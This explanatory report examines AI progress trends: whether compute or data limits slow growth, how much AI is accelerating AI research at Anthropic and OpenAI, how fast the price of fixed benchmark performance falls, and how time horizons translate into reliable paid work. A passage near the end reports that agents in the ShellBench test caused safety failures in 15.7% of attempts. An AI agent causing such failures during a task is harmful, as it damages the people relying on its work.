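OpenAI's pretraining loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before, which would be unlikely if data were severely short. But OpenAI measured that loss on code, where synthetic data and automatic checks work best. A shortage of human writing would show up more clearly in the loss on new prose, such as newspaper articles published after training. If the loss on new prose stayed flat over several larger models while the loss on code kept falling, that would be good evidence that human text had become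 the limit.

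## Could faster research make up for slower growth in computing power?

Faster research could probably make up for only part of the slowdown, unless AI systems take over much more of the research. Better methods have contributed about as much to recent progress as extra compute has. But researchers need compute to test new methods, and the AI agents that now help them need compute to run, so slower growth in compute would tend to slow the research too.

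### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from the compute needed for a fixed result. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. By 2026, better methods had cut the compute needed to train a model to the same pretraining loss by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year.

For newer models, researchers estimate how much capability should have risen from extra training compute alone and attribute the rest of the increase to algorithms. Economists estimate technological progress in a similar way, by subtracting the contribution of extra workers and machines from growth in output. The table compares estimates by Hans Gundlach's group and by Anson Ho, both cited by Cunningham and colleagues, with one from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025).

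| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models | Pretraining | 1.5-fold |
| Gundlach, frontier scale | Pretraining | 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All training | 3.5-fold |
| Ho, 2026 | All training | 10-fold |

Whitfill and colleagues start from METR's time horizon, which grew 3.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. They estimate that a tenfold increase in effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Effective compute must then have grown about 14-fold a year. Training compute grew roughly fourfold a year, so algorithmic efficiency must have grown about 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval of 2-fold to 37-fold.

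The choice of capability measure alone can produce a gap almost that wide. In the 15 months to November 2026, the ECI rose by 19 points a year, while time horizons grew about tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that ten times the compute adds about 15 ECI points. If training compute grew fivefold a year, algorithms would have improved about fourfold a year. The same calculation with time horizons gives more than 30-fold. Reinforcement learning may have helped models much more with METR's tasks than with the average benchmark. The 2.8 figure comes from only two families of models.

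Many methods also seem to improve efficiency mainly in large models. At Gundlach's two rates, seven years of progress would make small models about 17 times as efficient to train and frontier models about 610 times. The GPT-2 example doesn't fit this pattern well, since the gain was 700-fold even though GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. If Gundlach is right, part of the apparent progress in methods depends on ever larger training runs and would fade if those runs stopped growing.

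### A model in which research depends on compute

Whitfill and colleagues built a simple model of what a compute slowdown would do to time horizons. Its first equation relates the horizon, H, to training compute, C, and algorithmic efficiency, A:

H = k × (A × C)^γ

Here k is a constant and γ is about 0.45, so doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by 37%. The second equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve:

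dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as methods improve.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, this ratio rises and algorithms improve faster, until A^β catches up. If E^λ grows more slowly, the ratio falls and progress slows. Either way, the two growth rates come to match, and Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of any gap closes within months. From then on:

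growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If developers also keep the same balance between experiments and training, C and E grow at the same rate, and the two equations combine into one:

growth rate of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Everything in front of the last term is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. When a growth rate halves, doubling takes twice as long, so fourfold growth a year becomes twofold. The table shows this case with λ/β = 0.95, an estimate that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI.

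| | Compute grows 4-fold a year | Compute grows 2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.7-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Effective compute | 15-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Time horizon | 3.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 6.8 months | 13.6 months |

Whitfill and colleagues illustrated the consequences using OpenAI's forecasts of its spending on compute, which imply that growth will slow from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

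Some experimental evidence supports the relation between compute and horizon. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because each family uses the same methods throughout. The horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes, but levelled off slightly among the largest models. If that levelling off is real, the delays would be longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

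The result depends on the assumption that compute is the only input that limits research. Whitfill and colleagues made this assumption partly to keep the mathematics simple, and they note that it automatically rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself ever faster without more hardware. In an appendix, they also include human researchers as an input, using OpenAI's growth in researchers of about 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

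That correction is small because it includes only people. AI agents could add research labour far faster than hiring can. By a rough calculation with the figures in the appendix, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold.

### Horizons sped up without a matching rise in compute

The model assumes that horizons and compute both grow steadily, but horizon growth has sped up. The horizon's doubling time fell from about seven months to 3.6. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, a developer whose compute had been growing fourfold a year would have needed nearly 15-fold growth a year to produce that change. Spending on compute at OpenAI and Anthropic grew only three- to fourfold a year.

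*METR Time Horizons* concludes that capability depends less on compute than people believed, because reinforcement learning produced large gains with so little compute. This is evidence against a fixed link between compute and progress. It doesn't show that progress would continue through a compute slowdown, since both companies were still adding compute quickly when the time horizon began to grow faster.

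The faster trend also makes the 2033 date look too late. A working month is about 167 hours, and public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026. At one doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach 167 hours around September 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's forecast begins. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, they would reach it in mid-2028. The delay would then affect longer tasks, such as those that take a year.

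### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, which found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, at least on well-specified tasks. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR based its estimate on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may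 be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence allowed several interpretations.

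Outsiders also see less of the acceleration because the best models are not public. Mowshowitz writes that data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from early 2026, and an otherwise steady pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

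If AI really doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose training compute and algorithms each contribute one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four without faster growth in compute, algorithms must contribute three units, so they must improve three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery with the same experiments takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

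A tenfold gain in research labour within a year would exceed the 6.7-fold growth needed to offset the compute slowdown in the example above. But labour would have to grow 6.7-fold every year, because each discovery makes the next one harder. Over five years, that growth would multiply research labour by more than 13,000, and hiring at the old rate would supply a factor of about ten of that increase.

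Cotra's estimate also holds the growth of research compute fixed. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the argument is that a company whose researchers suddenly got more done would have good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses this model, which he takes from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Tripling software progress with labour alone takes about 7.4 times as much labour. If research compute also triples, three times as much labour is enough, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because experiments use far more compute than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development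 compute in 2024.

Another explanation is that Anthropic was late to large-scale reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that the slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled once, when the company introduced reasoning models in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. No one credits AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's pace should now stay roughly constant. If AI is driving the acceleration, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, unless new ideas get harder to find just as quickly.

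### Code, experiments and overall progress

Evidence from other companies is mixed. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, but in November its chief said AI's help in building new models was a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if good ideas are becoming scarcer, because AI could then do a large share of the research while the overall pace stays the same.

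OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments. OpenAI also believed it had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it expected overall progress to rise less than the amount of code or the number of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. A second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, tracks code changes and experiments alongside OpenAI's own version of the ECI. This index is the better test of whether the extra activity speeds up progress, because agents might double the number of experiments by running many that a researcher would have rejected as unpromising, which would hardly change capability.

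Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Surveys are no more reliable. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported 1.4- to 2-fold gains, while Anthropic's staff reported roughly fourfold gains in April. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, citing its small sample, the framing of its questions and past research showing that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. An influential 2025 experiment found that AI made engineers less productive.

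### When the feedback accelerates or fades

Cunningham and colleagues work out when the feedback loop between better AI and better algorithms would speed up by itself, with no growth in compute or human staff. They multiply three quantities:

strength of the loop = return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI gain from better algorithms

If the result is above 1, each round of improvement produces a larger one and progress accelerates. At exactly 1, progress continues at a constant percentage rate. Below 1, each round produces a smaller one and progress fades unless something else keeps growing.

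Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They estimate that a 2.7-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 ECI points. The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, so each extra ECI point must make research about 15% more productive.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's public models gained 16 points on the ECI. If AI had no effect on productivity at the start and a fourfold effect at the end, each point added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is probably too high, but the later reports of a twelvefold gain suggest the effect is growing. If productivity tripled in the seven months after April while the ECI rose by about 11 points, each point added roughly 10%, which is still below the threshold.

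A loop below the threshold can still add a lot to progress. At 9% per point, its strength is about 0.56, so a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total approaching 2.3%. But that total is a fixed multiple of the original improvement. If the growth of compute and staff halved, the growth of the total would eventually halve too, much as it does in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. Faster research can escape that limit only if the loop's strength reaches 1.

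Even then, the acceleration might be brief. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the run's compute to 55% of the original, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts it to 50.5%. The run cannot become more than twice as efficient unless someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call these brief accelerations growth spurts. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but it found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

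AI labour depends on compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so growth at that rate must end soon. After that, AI labour can grow only as fast as total compute, unless agents become more capable or need less compute to run.

In the earlier example, compute doubles each year and research labour must grow 6.7-fold, so agents would have to do about 3.3 times as much useful work per unit of compute each year. Part of that might come from running agents more efficiently. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run agents per unit of compute rose about 1.8-fold. If that pace continued, other improvements would have to make agents about 1.9 times as useful each year. That seems possible for a few years, provided that extra labour can replace the experiments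 there isn't enough compute to run.

Faster research may not make up for slower growth in computing power. If the only way to find out whether a method works at large scale is to train a large model, ten times as many researchers will mostly produce more ideas that are waiting to be tested. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could measure this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. A cheaper version would vary only the amount of AI labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

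## How fast is the price of a given capability falling?

The lowest price for reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year, according to two studies from 2026. Prices across the whole market have fallen much more slowly. The newest models cost more to use than the ones they replaced, so a customer who always wants the best model faces rising prices even as last year's best performance gets much cheaper.

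### Building the curve

The price at fixed performance is the lowest price at which anyone can buy a given benchmark score at a given date. To measure it, researchers choose a score, such as 75% on GPQA Diamond, and work out what each model that reaches it costs per question. Providers charge by the token, with separate prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes:

cost per question = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

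The cost of answering a question depends as much on the number of tokens as on the price of each. A model that writes 1,000 tokens at $10 per million costs one cent a question. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens at $2 per million costs four cents.

Ignoring the number of tokens can also hide a fall in cost. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The total cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled, and a chart of token prices would have shown AI getting more expensive.

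At each date, researchers record the price of the cheapest model that reaches the chosen score. This price falls in steps, when a cheaper model that reaches the score comes out or a provider cuts its price. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price. If the price falls 47% a quarter, 53% remains after three months and 0.53⁴ ≈ 7.9% after a year, or about a thirteenth.

### What the price studies found

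Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and combined them with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used. Their largest sample has 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond. Their main analysis covers all scores at once:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × date

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. β₂ is the yearly change in log price among models with equal scores. The researchers dropped any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, because a buyer who cared only about score and price would never choose it.

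The price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year on a practice version of the AIME mathematics competition (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the estimated factor was 4.7 a year, but this is based on 13 observations and the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen at all.

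To find out how much of the fall in price came from better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. Many companies can sell access to the same model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which they put at 30% a year. Their results imply these yearly factors.

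| Part of the fall | GPQA Diamond | Practice AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Remainder, probably competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The figure for algorithms holds only for the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given level of performance on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of only about 1.2 a year, before any adjustment for hardware. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed.

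*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), written with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI, finds a faster fall of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, since 2023 on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), gives falls of 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. DNA sequencing also became cheaper very quickly, but at about a quarter of the rate.

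Prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score. Roodman and Bye report an initial decline of 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, which slows to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, after two years. They suggest that a company can charge a premium until competitors match its model's performance. Their most striking example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, which cost 30 cents a question with an early model in OpenAI's o3 series in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. The price fell about 725-fold, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

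### Why the estimates differ so much

In an earlier estimate, from 2025, Epoch AI found that the price fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the score. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes this as the fall in price per token at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025. The study had few models for each benchmark, so a single release can dominate the fitted slope. For example, if a new model is 5.5 times cheaper than one released three months earlier, the yearly rate is about 900-fold.

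The rate of decline also depends on how hard a score is and how recently models first reached it. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern within GPQA Diamond, where the price of the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year and that of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A study that includes newly reached scores will therefore find some very fast declines. The 2025 estimate also ignored the extra tokens that reasoning models write, which made them look cheaper than they were. Epoch AI has since said that the estimate is not ideal evidence, partly because models may have trained on the benchmark questions.

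*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimate, using a price index like those statisticians use for computers. Zhu compared the posted prices of hundreds of models with a capability score estimated from many benchmarks, then calculated how the price of equal capability changed from month to month. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for equal capability fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). An index that followed the price of each existing model fell only 7% a year. Almost all of the benefit came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, so customers who kept using the same model gained little.

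Zhu's index includes every listed model, while Roodman tracks only the cheapest one that reaches a given score. This difference doesn't fully explain the gap between their estimates, because when Zhu looked only at the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025, the price still fell just 37% a year. That threshold was already low when the period began, and a 37% fall is about 1.6-fold, close to the 1.7-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found for the lowest scores on GPQA Diamond. The estimates may therefore differ mainly because the studies price different capabilities.

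Zhu also measured the price per completed task and found no clear decline. But the figures cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's record low prices, and Zhu applied token counts from the summer of 2026 to every earlier month. Zhu concludes that the figures can't be used to test Epoch AI's estimate.

### When AI becomes cheaper than a person

Suppose AI can do a task for $1,000 that a person would do for $200. If the AI price falls by a factor of r each year and the person's stays the same, AI becomes cheaper after t years, when:

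1,000 / r^t = 200, so t = ln 5 / ln r

At 13-fold a year, t is 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. The other estimates give very different dates.

| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | Months until AI is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Zhu, all models, per token | 38 |
| 4.7-fold | Roodman and Bye, scores reached two years ago | 12.5 |
| 5- to 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, best-value models | 8 to 12 |
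| 13-fold | Roodman, average | 7.5 |
| 75-fold | Roodman and Bye, newly reached scores | 4.5 |

A task that costs $1,000 is probably near the limit of what AI can do, so the faster rates are more likely to apply. But the calculation treats the task like a benchmark question. If the AI succeeds only half the time, a buyer needs two attempts on average, and at 13-fold a year the wait becomes about 11 months. A reader's comment on Roodman and Bye's article adds that real work also needs checking, often by a person, and that this cost will fall far more slowly. If each result needs a $50 check, the total cannot fall below $50, however cheap the model becomes.

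### Ord's argument about the newest models

While a fixed level of performance became cheaper, the best available performance became more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-setting model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both trends can happen at once because new records can use much more inference. If the price of inference falls by 90% but a new record takes 100 times as much inference, it costs 10 times as much as the last one.

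Ord argues that most of the recent gains came from this extra spending. He bases this on a comparison of Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 3.6, the model he assumes 3.7 was built on. For each benchmark, he drew a line showing how the newer model's score rose with the length of its output. The older model's distance below that line shows how much better the newer model was at the same length. The rest of the gain came from longer output.

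| Benchmark | Gain at equal length, in points | Gain from longer output, in points | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest problems in the MATH benchmark | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord points out that a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but must pay for inference on every question. If training costs $1 billion and customers ask 100 billion questions, training adds one cent to the cost of each, and twice as many questions would halve that. But output that is 30 times as long costs about 30 times as much to generate, however many customers there are.

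*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) estimates the hourly cost of AI agents from a METR chart of the time horizon that each model reached at different levels of spending. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that it completes half the time. Ord divides the cost of a task at that limit by that human time, and compares the result with a software engineer's rate of $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord concludes that practical uses of AI will fall further and further behind METR's trend in time horizons.

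Ord calls this moderate evidence and lists several weaknesses. The chart covers few models, he did not plot hourly costs against release dates, and METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of o1. The method probably also overstates costs, because it divides a spending limit by the horizon, and many tasks need much less than the limit. For example, a model might need a limit of $20 because a few four-hour tasks cost that much, but usually complete two-hour tasks for $2. If its horizon is two hours, Ord's method gives $10 an hour, although the typical two-hour task costs $1 an hour.

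### Denain's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI accepts that new abilities are often expensive to use at first but doubts that they stay expensive. All the models in Ord's hourly comparison were among the best available at release, so it could not show how cheap the same performance became later. Denain says prices fall because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones (distillation), teach models to reason more briefly, find ways to produce each token with less computation, and buy better chips. If it cost $50,000 to build a complex piece of software with the first AI able to do so, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

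Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores rose with and without a limit on cost, which allows a test of both positions. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose about half as fast with the limit as without it, which supports Ord, but on the practice AIME they rose about 85% as fast. A model costing 10 cents could match what a one-dollar model had achieved about three months earlier. So even if longer output caused 92% of the gain when reasoning models first appeared, most of that gain soon became available at the old price.

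Ord could still be right that practical use will lag further behind the frontier. Suppose the newest tasks become three times as expensive each year relative to a person's wages, while the price of any given task falls 13-fold a year. For each year that the frontier advances, the wait until its tasks become affordable grows by ln 3 / ln 13 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months. Affordable capability would advance at 1/1.43, or 70%, of the frontier's speed. If prices fell only fivefold a year, it would advance at about 60%. Either way, rising costs would slow the growth of affordable capability without stopping it.

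### Models that suit the test

Cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. Denain warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and that models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents. Choosing the cheapest model that passes a threshold widens this gap, because it favours models that happen to suit the test. There are now more models to choose from, and so more chances of such a fluke. Zhu counts 14 models above the median capability in January 2025 and 268 in July 2026.

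Training on benchmark questions could also distort the results. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine main benchmarks that allowed a check. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the gaps between their capability scores, which the price estimate depends on. Under one standard method of handling measurement error, the estimated price decline went from 53% to 30% a year. A benchmark can therefore rank models correctly and still greatly overstate how fast prices are falling. New questions that no model could have seen would give a better estimate.

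### Prices below cost

Prices might be falling because investors are covering AI companies' losses rather than because the technology is getting cheaper. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article suggests adding those losses to the prices, and expects that the decline would then be much slower. Posted prices can also overstate what customers pay, since large customers often negotiate discounts that outsiders can't see.

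Selling below cost can make AI look much cheaper than it is, but it can't easily keep prices falling fast for years. If costs fell fivefold a year while prices fell 13-fold, the ratio of price to cost would shrink 2.6-fold every year. A company that began by selling at cost would be charging about 6% of cost after three years. A company that began with a large profit margin could keep this up for longer, but it would eventually have to stop cutting its margin or take rapidly growing losses.

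Open-weight models are a useful check, because the companies that host them usually have no expensive new model to promote. Among these models, the price of a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and the practice AIME. This suggests that at least a four- to fivefold yearly fall at the cheap end of the market was real, though hosting companies may also sell at a loss to attract customers.

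### Do falling prices raise or lower revenue?

If the price of a service falls 13-fold, its revenue falls too unless customers buy at least 13 times as much. The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how much customers respond. If ε is constant, revenue is proportional to price^(1 − ε), so a 13-fold price cut would reduce revenue by 40% if ε is 0.8 and raise it by 67% if ε is 1.2. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026), a company blog post, predicts that cheaper AI will increase total spending, an effect known as the Jevons paradox.

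Total revenue also depends on what customers do with the money they save. Many seem to buy better models rather than pay less for the same performance. Zhu found that the average posted price per token rose by about 7% a year, even as the price of equal capability fell. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, reports that Anson Ho and Cheryl Wu put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion, so cheaper performance had not stopped revenue from growing. That growth may depend on the frontier continuing to advance. If nobody had a better model to sell, customers would have no reason to pay a premium, and competition could push prices towards the cost of running the models.

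### What a flatter price curve would mean

Price curves can flatten while capability rises quickly. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, although time horizons were doubling every few months. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's price curve for FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. The flat period is hard to reconcile with the threefold fall Denain found on the same test during 2025, unless the choice of score and models makes a large difference.

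Prices could stop falling because chips became scarce, because companies ended their discounts, or because developers used their best engineers to build stronger models instead of cheaper ones. The rise in chip rents in the first months of 2026 may have contributed to the flat period in Zhu's index. If Roodman and Bye are right, the price of any fixed score also falls more slowly as the score ages, even if the technology improves as fast as ever. A fair test would compare price falls for scores of the same age, for example in the first year after a model set a record in 2024 and in the first year after a model set one in 2026.

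A slower fall in open-weight prices would be more informative if chip rental prices stayed steady. If the slowdown lasted a year and appeared on several benchmarks, including new ones, it would suggest that developers were running out of ways to make models more efficient. That would be evidence of slower algorithmic progress, one input to capability. The price of AI labour for research would also fall more slowly.

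A rapid fall in price doesn't rule out a stall either. If no developer improved on the best model for two years, developers could still learn to match it with smaller models, and the price of its performance would keep falling. Some of that fall would come from distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one. Once small models had nearly caught up, further savings would have to come from better chips and more efficient methods.

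## Do higher benchmark scores become work that people will pay for?

Higher benchmark scores lead to useful work, but more slowly than METR's time horizons suggest. A model completes half of the tasks whose length equals its time horizon, and many jobs need a much higher success rate. Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks, and a program often can't check its quality.

### When half of the attempts fail

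An agent that fails half the time can still save labour if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose a job takes a person four hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person redoes the job whenever the agent fails. The person then spends an average of 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 hours per job, which saves an hour and a half.

Now suppose that the check misses one failure in ten, and that each missed failure takes 40 hours to fix. The person then redoes 45% of the jobs and repairs another 5%, so the average is 0.5 + 1.8 + 2 = 4.3 hours per job. Doing the work without the agent would be quicker.

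A simple model shows how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to become reliable. It assumes that the agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any point in a task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then:

p = 2^(−t/H)

An agent with a 50% time horizon of H completes half of the tasks of length H, a quarter of those of length 2H and an eighth of those of length 3H. For a required success rate p, the longest task it can handle has length t = H × log₂(1/p).

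| Success rate | Longest task, as a share of H | Longest task if H is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 23 minutes |

In this model, H must grow 69-fold before an agent that completes a given task half the time can complete it 99% of the time. That is 6.1 doublings, or about 22 months at one doubling every 3.6 months.

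Measured 80% horizons are shorter than a constant failure rate would predict. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. OpenAI's earlier o3 had an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, compared with a predicted 30. If the 27-hour model had the same ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons as GPT-5, its 80% horizon would be 4.9 hours instead of 8.7.

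The model's predictions are too optimistic because tasks of the same length vary in how well they suit AI, as GPT-5's results showed. A few short tasks that an agent can't do at all are enough to lower its 80% horizon.

This unevenness matters to a buyer. If an agent had a 60% chance on every attempt at every task, three attempts and a reliable check would solve 94% of tasks. If it always solved the same 60%, retrying would not help, but the buyer could learn which tasks to give it. In Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026), a test of 12 models over 53,100 runs, the best agents failed at nearly four tasks in ten and performed inconsistently. Safety failures occurred in 15.7% of attempts, and these can cost the buyer more than an unfinished task.

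### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published success rates for the tasks its researchers give to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the share that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

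OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. If half of an agent's tasks were monitoring and half were writing this code, it would succeed at 52% of them. If the split moved to 80:20, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agent. Changes in delegation can also lower the rate, because researchers who come to trust an agent may give it harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI could separate these effects from changes in the agents' ability by giving the October agents a sample of the March tasks.

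The success rate also depends on how OpenAI counts uncertain outcomes. Its September report used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and excluded those the classifier found uncertain. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 47 fail and 13 are uncertain, the reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be as low as 40%. A task that needs help can still save time, though. In the six months before that report, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

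These rates can be converted into rough time horizons by assuming that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Method | 50% horizon in March | 50% horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve, both groups | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5.0 months |
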